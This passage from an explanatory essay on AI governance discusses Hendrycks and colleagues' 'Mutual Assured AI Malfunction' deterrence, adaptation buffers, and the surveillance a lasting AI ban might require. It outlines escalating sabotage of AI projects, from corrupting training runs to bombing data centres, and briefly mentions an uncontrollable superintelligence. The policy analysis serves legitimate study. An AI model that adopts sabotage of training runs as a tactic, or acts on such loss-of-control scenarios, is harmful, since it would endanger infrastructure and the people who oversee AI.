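Hendrycks and colleagues think that rivals will deter each other even without a treaty. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state seemed close to building a superintelligence, others would sabotage the project for fear that the state would lose control of the system or use it to dominate them. A state that expected this sabotage would have less reason to start.

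A rival could escalate from espionage to secretly corrupting a training run, then to open cyberattacks on the site's cooling or power, and finally to bombing the data centre or the power station that supplies it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that large projects would be very hard to protect. Surface buildings cannot withstand hypersonic missiles, and an underground site would take three to five times as long to build, during which a rival could sabotage the construction. To keep the standoff from becoming a war, they propose that states make these steps of escalation clear in advance, build large data centres away from cities, and allow enough inspection to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

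Sabotage could improve two inputs of the whole-regime calculation, because it could stop projects that monitors had found and the threat of it could deter others. But nobody can sabotage a project they do not know about, so sabotage offers little against a small hidden project. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that threats work poorly on terrorists and would rely on chip controls to stop them, which raises the problem of unregistered chips again.

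Even between large states, it is unclear what should trigger an attack, because AI progress may be gradual. A treaty with a numerical limit would at least give both sides the same definition of a violation. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades, and they hope fear of sabotage will persuade states to accept better verification.

### Preparing for AI to spread

Other researchers doubt that governments can stop powerful AI from spreading, and would put more effort into limiting the harm it does. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, argue that controlling development becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it also blocks beneficial uses. They present adaptation as a complement to such controls. Adaptation is closer to disease control than to eradication.

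The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, leading advocates of resilience, point out that a model asked to write a persuasive e-mail has no information about whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster, so e-mail filters and browsers are better places to stop the fraud. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* adds that preventing the spread of nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. That effort was at least partly enforceable because the weapons need enriched uranium, which few can produce. Training an AI model similarly requires AI chips, which have even fewer manufacturers, but a finished model can be copied without them.

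A recent case gives this view some support. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models in June 2026. The company could comply only by switching them off for everyone, and it noted that people could already reproduce the vulnerability in question with rival systems.

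Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, accepts that dangerous capabilities will spread and asks how to use the time before they do. *Helen Toner*, her interview with The Cognitive Revolution, describes this "adaptation buffer" as the time between when a capability is first demonstrated and when it becomes widely accessible. During that time, software companies could repair weaknesses that a new model can exploit, and health agencies could stockpile protective equipment. The faster the computation needed for a capability falls, the shorter the buffer will be, and it would end early if someone stole or published the original model.

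Resilience works only if defenders can use the time well. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that attackers have a strong advantage in bioterrorism and in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, because populations and power grids take a long time to protect. *New AI safety treaty paper out* points out that many plans for safe AI assume defence has the advantage, yet few researchers have tested this assumption. Resilience is a reasonable aim against fraud or hacking, since societies can recover from many such attacks and learn from them, but it is much less reassuring against a superintelligence that nobody can control, because societies may not get the chance to recover.

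### The power needed to enforce a ban

Even people who take the danger seriously may fear the government that a lasting ban would require. Renting 260 H100s for 90 days costs about $1.1 million at the 2025 price of $2 an hour. If the computation needed for a given result kept falling threefold a year, the same result would cost about $20 ten years later at that price. Progress may well stop long before then. But if it continued, and restrictions on research slowed it to 1.5-fold a year, the cost would still fall to about $20,000. Millions of people could afford that, and inspectors might end up watching ordinary computers and private conversations about research.

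The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an extreme form of such surveillance, in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones that stream to monitoring stations. Few supporters of an AI ban want anything like it. The objection is that a ban meant to last many decades may have to move toward it as training gets cheaper, and may need a world authority strong enough to overrule countries that refuse to take part. Officials could also use the monitoring system against political opponents.

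Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement creates some risk of authoritarian rule, but consider it smaller than the risk on the current path. Leaving advanced AI uncontrolled does not necessarily protect freedom, because it could give a government or company the means for mass surveillance, propaganda and repression. Their draft is also much less intrusive than Bostrom's tag, since it concentrates on chip owners, factories and a limited group of researchers. This is a good answer while dangerous training still takes hundreds of specialised chips, but it would become much weaker if a few home computers were enough.

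Governments could reduce the danger by limiting what inspectors may search and by making the ban temporary. But temporary measures can become permanent. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, Germany suspended its oldest nuclear reactors for three months and never restarted them. Under the proposal by Scher and colleagues, members of the agreement could change the limits later, but they might never agree that a more powerful system was safe. A fixed end date would avoid an indefinite ban, but developers could stockpile chips and prepare to resume training the day the ban expired.
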